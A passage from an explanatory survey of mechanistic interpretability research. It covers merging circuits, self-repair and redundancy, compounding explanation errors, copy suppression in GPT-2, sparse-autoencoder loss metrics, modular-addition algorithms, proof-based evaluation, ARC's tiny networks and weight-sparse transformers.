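The researchers then merged the circuits one weight matrix at a time, keeping a change only if every circuit's detection score stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. They used the circuits to transcribe syllables made of one vowel and one consonant, with another circuit to determine which came first. Accuracy was 66.0% with separate circuits and 64.8% with merged ones, even though at least some of the merged circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices.

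The order of merging affected accuracy. Separate circuits identified the right vowel 82.3% of the time. Adding vowels to the merged circuit one by one reduced this to 77.9%, but merging them in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on gave 81.8%. One plausible reason is that the first vowel goes through only four merges when vowels are merged in pairs, compared with 14 when they are added one by one, so there are fewer chances to lose accuracy on it.

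Dozens of circuits can share parts with little damage, which is encouraging, but the damage is small partly because the procedure rejects any merge that causes too much. Someone explaining a trained network can't reject merges, because the network has already joined its circuits in a particular way and the explanation has to match it.

### Building on a checked circuit

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, came closer to Olah's proposal by starting with a circuit they had checked unusually thoroughly. They trained small transformers to add numbers, worked out the algorithm the models used, tested every kind of difficult case they could identify, and required at least 99.9999% accuracy.

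The hardest cases are those where a carry passes through many digits, as in 44444 + 55556 = 100000. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the whole chain of carries before writing anything. For each pair of digits, it computes one of three results:

- if the digits sum to 10 or more, there is a carry
- if they sum to exactly 9, there is a carry only if one arrives from the right
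- if they sum to 8 or less, there is no carry

It then combines these results across the digits. An earlier one-layer model could pass a carry across two digits but not three or more. It was still about 99% accurate, because long chains of carries are rare. A high average score can therefore hide a circuit's failures in cases where many of its parts have to work together.

Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a checked addition model into a larger, untrained model, then trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one of these mixed models, 42 of the 48 inserted parts (each an attention head or MLP layer at one position in the text) were still involved in addition, and 40 were also involved in subtraction with a positive answer. Knowing the addition circuit helped the researchers understand the new model, because subtraction used borrowing steps much like addition's carrying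 steps.

However, most of the inserted parts now performed extra tasks. A head that used to compute the last digit of a sum now also computed the last digit of a difference, and other parts of the model apparently selected whichever was needed. The original checks no longer covered what these heads did. Quirke and colleagues did not consider the mixed models fully verified, because they did not yet understand the whole algorithm.

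They also tried to preserve the checked parts by copying the original weights back every 100 training steps, which lowered accuracy. A later version of the paper gives figures for two six-digit models. Resetting only the important attention heads left three addition errors and eight subtraction errors per million problems. Resetting the MLP layers too, in a slightly different model, left 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors per million. Two models are too few to be sure, but it looks as though the attention heads could stay almost the same while the MLP layers had to change to accommodate subtraction.

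*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes a stricter method, which installs a symbolic program as the circuit's attention mechanism and then adjusts only parameters that contribute nothing when the program is removed. This should stop the rest of the network from learning to do the task without the program. The method keeps the checked part intact, but it applies to circuits that people have put into a network and doesn't explain the ones that training produced.

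### Parts that look useless one at a time

Even if no part has changed, tests of single parts can miss what they do together. Suppose a network computes

y = max(a, b)

and both a and b are 1, so y is 1. If we remove a by setting it to 0, y is still 1 because of b. If we remove b instead, y is still 1 because of a. Separate tests would suggest that neither part matters, but removing both reduces y to 0.

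Adding up the effects of single removals can also overestimate the effect of removing the parts together. If y = min(a, b) and both inputs are 1, removing either one reduces y from 1 to 0. These separate effects add up to 2, but removing both inputs reduces y by only 1. The sum can therefore be too small or too large, depending on how the network combines the parts.

Chen and colleagues found an example in GPT-2, a three-connection circuit for IOI that runs from the input through an MLP layer and an attention head to the output. Removing any one of the connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing between two names. This is more complicated than the max example because the connections must also interact with other routes through the model. If they mattered only as a chain, cutting one would do as much damage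 as cutting two.

In the max example, both parts are active all the time. A network can also have backups that become active only after damage, as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit mostly do. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw the same thing when they ablated whole layers, and called it the hydra effect. This kind of self-repair can occur even in networks that weren't trained to cope with ablation.

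Self-repair is a particular problem for joining circuits. Suppose someone replaces a name mover with a slightly wrong description of it, and the description passes its test because a backup compensates for the error. A description of the backup, based on how it behaves when the name mover is intact, also passes when tested separately. When both replacements are used together, they fail because nothing corrects the error in the first.

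Redundancy also affected the arithmetic models. Quirke and colleagues mapped the parts that seemed to matter, then disabled everything else. The mapped parts were enough for addition but not for subtraction in the mixed models. The researchers had missed some attention heads in the last layer that carried the same information about borrowing, and restoring a small group of them recovered subtraction.

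The obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination, but even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have too many combinations to try. Disabling everything outside a proposed circuit, as Quirke and colleagues did, takes fewer tests and can reveal that something is missing. It doesn't show which parts are missing, so researchers still have to search for them.

### How errors build up

Suppose researchers replace 100 pieces of a network with explanations, each of which preserves 99% of the network's behaviour by itself. If these fractions multiply, the 100 explanations together preserve about 37% of the behaviour (0.99^100). If each preserved 99.9%, together they would preserve about 90%. Small improvements to each explanation therefore make a large difference when many are combined.

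Most published circuits are well below either figure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), for example, looked for circuits that were 85% faithful. At that level, five pieces would leave 44% and ten would leave 20%. These estimates are rough, because a faithfulness score is an average over inputs, not the probability that an explanation is right.

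Suppose a combined explanation is built from 100 smaller ones, each of which fails on 1% of inputs, and a single failure is enough to spoil the result. If the failures are random and independent, the combined explanation works on about 37% of inputs. If all 100 fail on the same inputs, perhaps because those inputs contain unusual words, it works on 99%. If no two fail on the same input, it works on none. Researchers therefore need to know which inputs each explanation gets wrong, not only how many.

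Losses also matter less when most pieces are irrelevant to a given input. If only five of the 100 affect the answer, about 95% of the behaviour remains.

Some networks can also remove errors as they go. A carry in addition should be either 0 or 1. If an approximate explanation gives 0.9 and the next part treats anything above 0.5 as 1, the error disappears. Later steps of the same kind would also remove small errors. Quirke and colleagues found that the part of their models that uses the carry behaves like this, with an output that jumps instead of changing gradually. Digital computers depend on the same principle, which lets them run billions of steps without small voltage errors building up.

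We don't know how much of a large language model works this way. A ReLU removes small errors below zero but passes on errors above zero in full. An error may grow where the next part depends on exact values. For instance, a slight error in explaining where an attention head attends could lead to the head copying an entirely different word.

Researchers could measure this directly by replacing two pieces with their explanations, first separately and then together, and comparing the losses. If the joint loss is close to what multiplication predicts, the pieces probably fail independently. If it is much larger, one may have been compensating for the other. If it is smaller, their errors overlap or cancel. Repeating the test with four pieces, then eight, would show whether understanding can grow before anyone has explained the whole network. None of the experiments above ran this test with explanations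 of what the parts compute, though Wei and colleagues did something similar with the circuits themselves.

### Where one circuit ends

All of this assumes that we can say where one circuit stops and the next begins. Merullo and colleagues admit that the criteria for including a component are not very well defined. They used the top 2% of heads because that was the smallest share containing the heads they had identified for both tasks. A different cutoff would have changed the 78% figure.

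Another approach is to keep only what several circuits have in common. *The Validation Gap* (2025) defines a circuit for arithmetic as the connections that appear for all eight wordings of the problem. This removes parts that deal with a particular wording, which is sensible for studying arithmetic in general. But the model may need some of those parts to answer any actual question, and they could link the arithmetic to the rest of the text.

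The choice of examples can also merge circuits that the model keeps largely separate. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit for one task worked very badly on the other task. Yet a standard search on the mixture returned a single circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions. This was about as good as the separate circuits or better, though only 28% of the combined circuit's connections belonged to both separate circuits. Someone who didn't know the examples were mixed could easily have taken the combined circuit for one mechanism.

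When the same study compared circuits for variants of a single task, each circuit worked on the other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs. In another 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's examples.

The box task shows that there may be no sharp boundary between circuits. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared most of their connections, and the overlap shrank steadily as the positions got further apart. We could count these as one circuit, two or eight, and we couldn't tell from the data which is right.

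A boundary between two parts of a network is easier to justify where a value with a clear meaning passes between them, such as the identity of the previous word or the carry in an addition. Researchers can set that value by hand and check that the later part responds as it would if the earlier part had produced it. They can also check that changes to the earlier part affect the later one only through that value. A circuit found by ranking connections on a set of examples usually has no such value at its edge, so there is no obvious place to attach the next circuit.

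## Explaining whole components and whole small models

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) explains only one behaviour of GPT-2 small. It doesn't explain what its 26 attention heads do on text unrelated to that task. Researchers can instead pick one component and try to explain everything it does. This is harder, because the explanation has to hold on any text. But it is also more useful for extending our understanding to the rest of the network, since a component whose whole role is known should behave predictably when it appears in another circuit.

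An explanation of a whole component or small model needs a measure of how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Researchers have used several measures, some much stricter than others, and only explanations of very small networks have met the strictest.

### One attention head in GPT-2 small

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what a single head, L10H7, does across OpenWebText, a collection of web pages resembling GPT-2's training data. The head has about 200,000 parameters and is one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

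Their explanation is that the head stops the model from repeating itself too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because words that have appeared once often appear again. The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The head has no special role concerning names. In an IOI sentence, it lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers predict that word and it is already in the sentence.

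Much of the evidence comes from the weights. When the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's score, and for 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the model is about to predict a token, the head should attend to earlier copies of it. In a simplified setting, the token that matches the prediction gets the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

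To measure coverage, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except what the explanation describes. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the same token's score. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero if they are identical:

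effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head / divergence with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%. If ablating the head shifted the predictions by 0.100, for instance, restricting it would shift them by only about 0.023.

This is an impressive figure for a test on ordinary web text, but it depends on the measure. The explanation covered 82% of the head's effect when the researchers used the average change in loss, and 45% when they used the size of the change at each token, ignoring its direction. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them, so errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The same kind of restriction preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of copy suppression, and 76.9% is closer to the baseline than it looks.

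The restricted head also keeps its real attention to the tokens that pass the filter, so the test doesn't check whether the explanation predicts how much attention each token gets. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, and the score fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they included related words, such as plurals, and fitted two correction numbers for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the corrections add around 100,000 fitted numbers to the explanation of a head that has only twice that many parameters.

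Even so, knowing the head's general role helped explain self-repair in another circuit. McDougall and colleagues found that 39% of the self-repair after ablating the name movers came from the two negative heads, which had less to suppress once the name movers stopped predicting "Mary". The backup name movers work differently, and the researchers could only partly explain them.

### What a small rise in loss can hide

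Researchers usually measure how much an explanation of a larger part of a language model leaves out by its effect on the loss. They replace a layer's activations with those the explanation reproduces and see how much worse the model predicts text. The rise in loss is often small, but it can cancel the benefit of most of the computation used in training, because loss falls very slowly as that computation increases.

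Suppose that

loss = 1.7 + *k* × compute^(−0.05)

where 1.7 is the unpredictability of text that no model can remove and *k* is a constant. These figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular model. A model with a loss of 2.0 is 0.3 above the floor, and one with a loss of 2.1 is 0.4 above it. The ratio of their training compute is

(0.3 / 0.4)^20 ≈ 0.003.

If inserting an explanation raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, the model predicts text about as well as one trained on 0.3% of the compute. For a much worse model, an equal rise from 4.5 to 4.6 on this curve is equivalent to losing only half of the compute.

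A common score called "loss recovered" makes the gap look even smaller. It divides the rise in loss from inserting the explanation by the rise from setting the same activations to zero, and subtracts the result from 1. Setting all the activations at some depth of the model to zero might raise the loss from 2.0 to 13. The explanation that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, which the 0.3% figure also describes, would then score 1 − 0.1/11, or 99%.

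Bushnaq raised this objection to the scores researchers reported for sparse autoencoders in 2024. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from the 16-million-feature autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 and described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). By Bushnaq's account, with this autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That figure is for one autoencoder at one layer, but a circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

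Most researchers who replied accepted that loss recovered is misleading when the baseline is zero ablation, but they disagreed about what to use instead. Converting a loss into compute requires the losses of smaller models of the same kind, and the result is sensitive to the curve fitted to them. In the example above, lowering the curve's floor from 1.7 to 1.5 changes the result from 0.3% to 2.6%. Some researchers therefore preferred to report the plain rise in loss or to compare it with the rise from mean ablation.

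Others thought that an autoencoder could be useful despite a large loss of equivalent compute, and that performance on particular tasks would be more informative. For example, if GPT-3.5 solved half as many programming problems as GPT-4, and GPT-4 kept 80% of its score with an explanation inserted, the explanation would have to capture something that GPT-3.5 lacks. Predicting ordinary web text well doesn't show this, because a model can predict many common words without its more sophisticated mechanisms.

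The compute measure also shows how large a gap is, but not what causes it. A model that predicts as badly as one trained on 0.3% of the compute has not necessarily lost 99.7% of its mechanisms, because the replacement might have added a little noise to all of them. Low loss doesn't guarantee understanding either. As Bushnaq pointed out, a copy of the network's own activations reproduces them perfectly, but nobody would count it as an explanation.

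*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports a similar problem with R², the share of the variation in the activations that an autoencoder reproduces. In the middle layers tested, activations varied more in larger models, so R² could look better even when the autoencoder preserved less of the model's behaviour. For example, if the squared error doubles from 10 to 20 while the variance rises from 100 to 400, R² improves from 0.90 to 0.95. The log describes a small set of experiments and doesn't present the result as a general law or a limit on interpretability.

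The same caution applies to results about neurons. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest neuron activations in a Qwen model, they accepted a 2.9% rise in loss. On the illustrative curve, a rise of that size from a loss of 2.0 is equivalent to keeping about 3% of the training compute. The true figure for that model could be quite different, but readers can learn little from the 2.9% alone about how much the weak activations contribute.

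### Networks that add on a circle

Researchers can get much closer to explaining a whole network if they train it to do one simple task. The most studied example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, training it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model has about 227,000 parameters, slightly more than the single head from GPT-2.

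The network places each number on a circle. Number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network stores the position as a cosine and a sine, then adds two angles using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

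On any one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. For example, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with *k* = 14, where the right answer scores 1, but it scores −0.99 on the circle with *k* = 35.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula involving only one of the circles, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% without affecting accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing all the others reduced it by 70%, so most of what the explanation leaves out of the output is probably noise.

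This loss of 3% is far less worrying than a similar one would be in a language model. The network got practically every sum right, with a loss of about 0.0000002, which left little for the remaining computation to do.

The network memorised its training examples early but could not add new pairs until much later, when its accuracy on them jumped, a phenomenon called grokking. By tracking the five frequencies from their explanation, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit had formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, which accuracy alone had not shown. The jump came afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

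The researchers described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but 79 neurons did not fit the formulas well enough to be replaced by them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that the account described the MLP layer's input and output without explaining how its neurons turned one into the other.

### Two algorithms or one

An explanation of one network is more valuable if it carries over to similar ones. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59 and concluded in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the networks don't all use the same algorithm. Some use what the researchers called the clock algorithm, which adds angles as described above. Others use the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and so puts the result inside the circle.

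The midpoint of two numbers on the circle lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of their sum. The network can therefore find the sum by doubling the midpoint's angle. The resulting score is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first gets smaller as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, reaching zero when they are opposite. On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite, and so are 11 and 5. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums on the clock are 2 and 4, so a network using only this circle cannot distinguish them. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

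For one isolated circle in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. That network had fixed attention, which gave equal weight to both numbers. Networks with ordinary attention looked like clocks. As attention moved from fixed to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later along that range.

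Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain most of these.

Later work disputes that the clock and pizza algorithms are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' original networks and studied all the neurons belonging to one circle as a group. In both networks, the inputs to those neurons formed a flat disc, as expected if the network adds the points rather than the angles. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock, as originally described, does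 not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a common description based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

Yip and colleagues' results also blur the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. They studied a network with fixed attention, which should use the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula fitted its outputs better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The network's neurons carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which compensates for the pizza algorithm's failures when two numbers are nearly opposite. When they isolated one part of the neurons' computation, the pizza formula fitted better.

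The disagreement is therefore partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. Two networks can combine their inputs in the same way but differ in how their outputs depend on the distance between those inputs. Anyone who wants to reuse an explanation needs to know which of these it covers. It is also sobering that the question has stayed open so long for networks this simple. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still examines how two-layer networks use their circular features and how training produces them.

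### Guarantees derived from an explanation

Ablation tests an explanation only on average. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

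The head attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the number that is smaller by one, so most of its attention goes to the largest number. It then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to the attention each receives.

A proof in this setting is mainly a calculation on the network's weights whose result can never exceed the true accuracy. The most obvious calculation runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network, and adding a fifth number would create 64 times as many inputs. An explanation makes shorter calculations possible. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, one can check groups of similar sequences together and allow for the small effect of order.

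Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing this, and the following table gives averages for three of them. The number of unexplained dimensions is, roughly, the number of separate values a proof must check because the explanation doesn't supply them.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
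| Separate the network's pathways, then check each in full | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what happens inside the pathways | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The network is equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation treats as noise. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can change the output by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof based only on their sizes has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5 before these effects are added, the network will nearly always get it right, but the proof can't guarantee that it will.

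Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to proofs of this kind. As with joined circuits, the total damage depends on how the errors combine. Ablation shows how they combine on the tested inputs, but a proof has to establish why they can't combine badly.

The length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee both help in judging an explanation. A vague explanation leaves more cases for the proof to check, and an inaccurate one gives a weak guarantee. Among the shortest proofs, leaving out one refinement in the treatment of the noise reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 70% to 35%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach for grading explanations from any source, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

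Yip and colleagues applied the method to the harder case of an MLP layer, in the fixed-attention network described above. They found that the neurons in each circle approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the score the network needs. Earlier accounts had left out this step.

The approximation's actual error is only 3–5%, depending on the circle, but the tightest upper bound the researchers could prove without running every input was 48–70%. Any bound below 100% is informative, but this one is more than ten times the actual error. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the network spaces its rectangles so that excess area in one place cancels a shortage nearby. The explanation also requires every neuron to have matching input and output frequencies, which was true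 in only 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining neural networks, thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters and failed.

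These failures are partly due to a demanding standard. For ARC, an explanation of a network is an estimate of its accuracy deduced from the weights, without trying examples. One test is whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. This is difficult because sampling takes little computation to give a good estimate. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 1,000 random inputs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

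ARC's test of full understanding is stricter and counts surprise in bits. If an explanation relies on checking something that had a one in two chance of being true, that adds one bit, and something with a one in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total also includes any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, so that training can account for all the surprise.

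The clearest success is a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers and has to say which is the second largest. Its decision depends on the sign of

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six regions. In four regions, the decision is right whatever the exact values. In the other two, it is right as long as *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two inputs are almost the same, and ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to match this. The checks cost about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of optimisation involved.

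The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input, so checking every one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one at a time and finds the second largest 95.3% of the time. ARC analyzed it much as Olah proposed, starting with a small circuit and extending it. Two neurons get almost no input from the others. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and the other holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. Two more neurons take input mainly from these, and a fifth takes input from those four. Two of these last three neurons take the largest number seen so far, excluding one particular earlier number, and subtract the latest number.

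These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one.

But the explanation of the trained network stopped at five neurons. Most of the other 11 have strong connections to many neurons, so ARC couldn't add them one at a time in the same way. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons further along the chain. Readers who took up the problem after the release described more of the network's behaviour, but largely by fitting formulas to observed activations, whereas ARC's standard requires deriving those patterns from the weights.

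This standard arguably requires more than understanding. Someone could know what every neuron does and still be unable to calculate the network's accuracy with less compute than sampling takes. That knowledge would be enough for most purposes. The standard makes more sense for failures too rare to appear in any feasible sample, which ARC gives as one of its main applications. Olah hopes to show that a model will never do a certain harmful thing, which would also require ruling out such rare failures.

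A tiny network may also be harder to explain, neuron for neuron, than a larger one. ARC's handmade network needs 22 neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maximums. The trained network has only 16, so it presumably combines or skips some of the maximums, which a larger network might have kept separate. ARC still regards understanding models like these as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks.

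## Training networks so that their circuits are small

ARC could not extend its explanation of the 432-parameter network past five neurons because most of the others have strong connections to many neurons. One response is to train networks that don't have this problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. The resulting models have many neurons, each with only a few connections. Gao and colleagues call these models weight-sparse and ordinary models dense.

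### Forcing weights to zero

Training begins with a dense transformer. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

Forcing most of a network's weights to zero should discourage it from spreading a concept over many neurons. A concept stored in ten neurons needs connections into and out of all ten, and the network has few connections available. It should also prevent the accidental weights between unrelated features that make transcoders hard to read. Leo Gao, who led the project, explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing weights to zero is a straightforward way to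 remove these accidental connections reliably.

### Pruning to a minimal circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, a process called pruning.

The units of these circuits, called nodes, are single neurons, single channels (one number each) inside attention heads, or single channels through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An optimiser switches off as many nodes as it can while keeping the loss on the task low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 = 0.86).

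Switched-off nodes stay at their average activation over all the training text, which contains many kinds of code. This is a harder test than the one Wang and colleagues used for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, because they averaged over similar sentences, and those averages contain hints about the task.

Gao and colleagues also tried activation patching, which gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the nodes that carry the name.

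### A circuit that closes a string

In Python, text can go between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The model therefore has to look back to the opening mark, which it does with a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections.

An opening double quote writes to one residual channel and an opening single quote to another. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of quote. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

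An attention head in a later layer reads both neurons' outputs. It uses the detector's output as its key and the classifier's output as its value, which is what it copies. Its query at the end of the text is practically constant, so it attends to the position where the detector was active. In simplified form, the head computes

result = sum over earlier positions of (attention × quote type),

where the quote type is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for anything else. If 90% of the head's attention falls on the opening mark, the result is 0.9 for a double quote and −0.9 for a single one. A positive result raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative one raises the score of the single quote.

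The researchers checked some of these descriptions outside the task. Fixing the query at a constant value on all kinds of code raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so a constant query accounts for about 82% of the query's contribution. On ordinary code, one channel the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean, and other nodes in the circuit have additional meanings.

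The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections in total, and this circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following them, without having a task in mind. This would be a big advantage for building understanding outward, because a researcher could start from the quote detector and examine each of the other 32 connections in turn.

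### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages them over the preceding text, so its output is larger inside a nested list. Another head in a later layer makes the model output two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they too take some kind of average.

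The prediction is good evidence for the explanation because it could have failed and could be tested without the pruned circuit. But this circuit would be much harder to find by following connections. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 59 nodes with 1,217 more connections. They simplified the circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate, and they warn that doing this carelessly can hide superposition.

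The set-or-string circuit is only partly understood. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the code assigns its value, and a later head finds that position by matching the name. This works much like an induction circuit, the pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as equally good circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and makes it more capable. Doubling the number of neurons this way halves the average number of connections per neuron, and there are more ways to arrange the connections.

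In the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares these circuits with the IOI circuit, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex. Closing a string seems easier to memorise as a rule than IOI, and Gao acknowledges that it is awkward to compare a model built to be readable with an existing one, but the difference is still large.

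Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but gain little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix. Training also has to calculate updates for the weights that are currently zero, since any of them might become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues think that better methods could reduce the compute needed, but that sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones.

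They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may be more efficient than limiting how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, only eight of which can be active on any token. A language model using written descriptions of the neurons could distinguish texts that activated them from texts that didn't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. They estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight while keeping the loss the same requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide.

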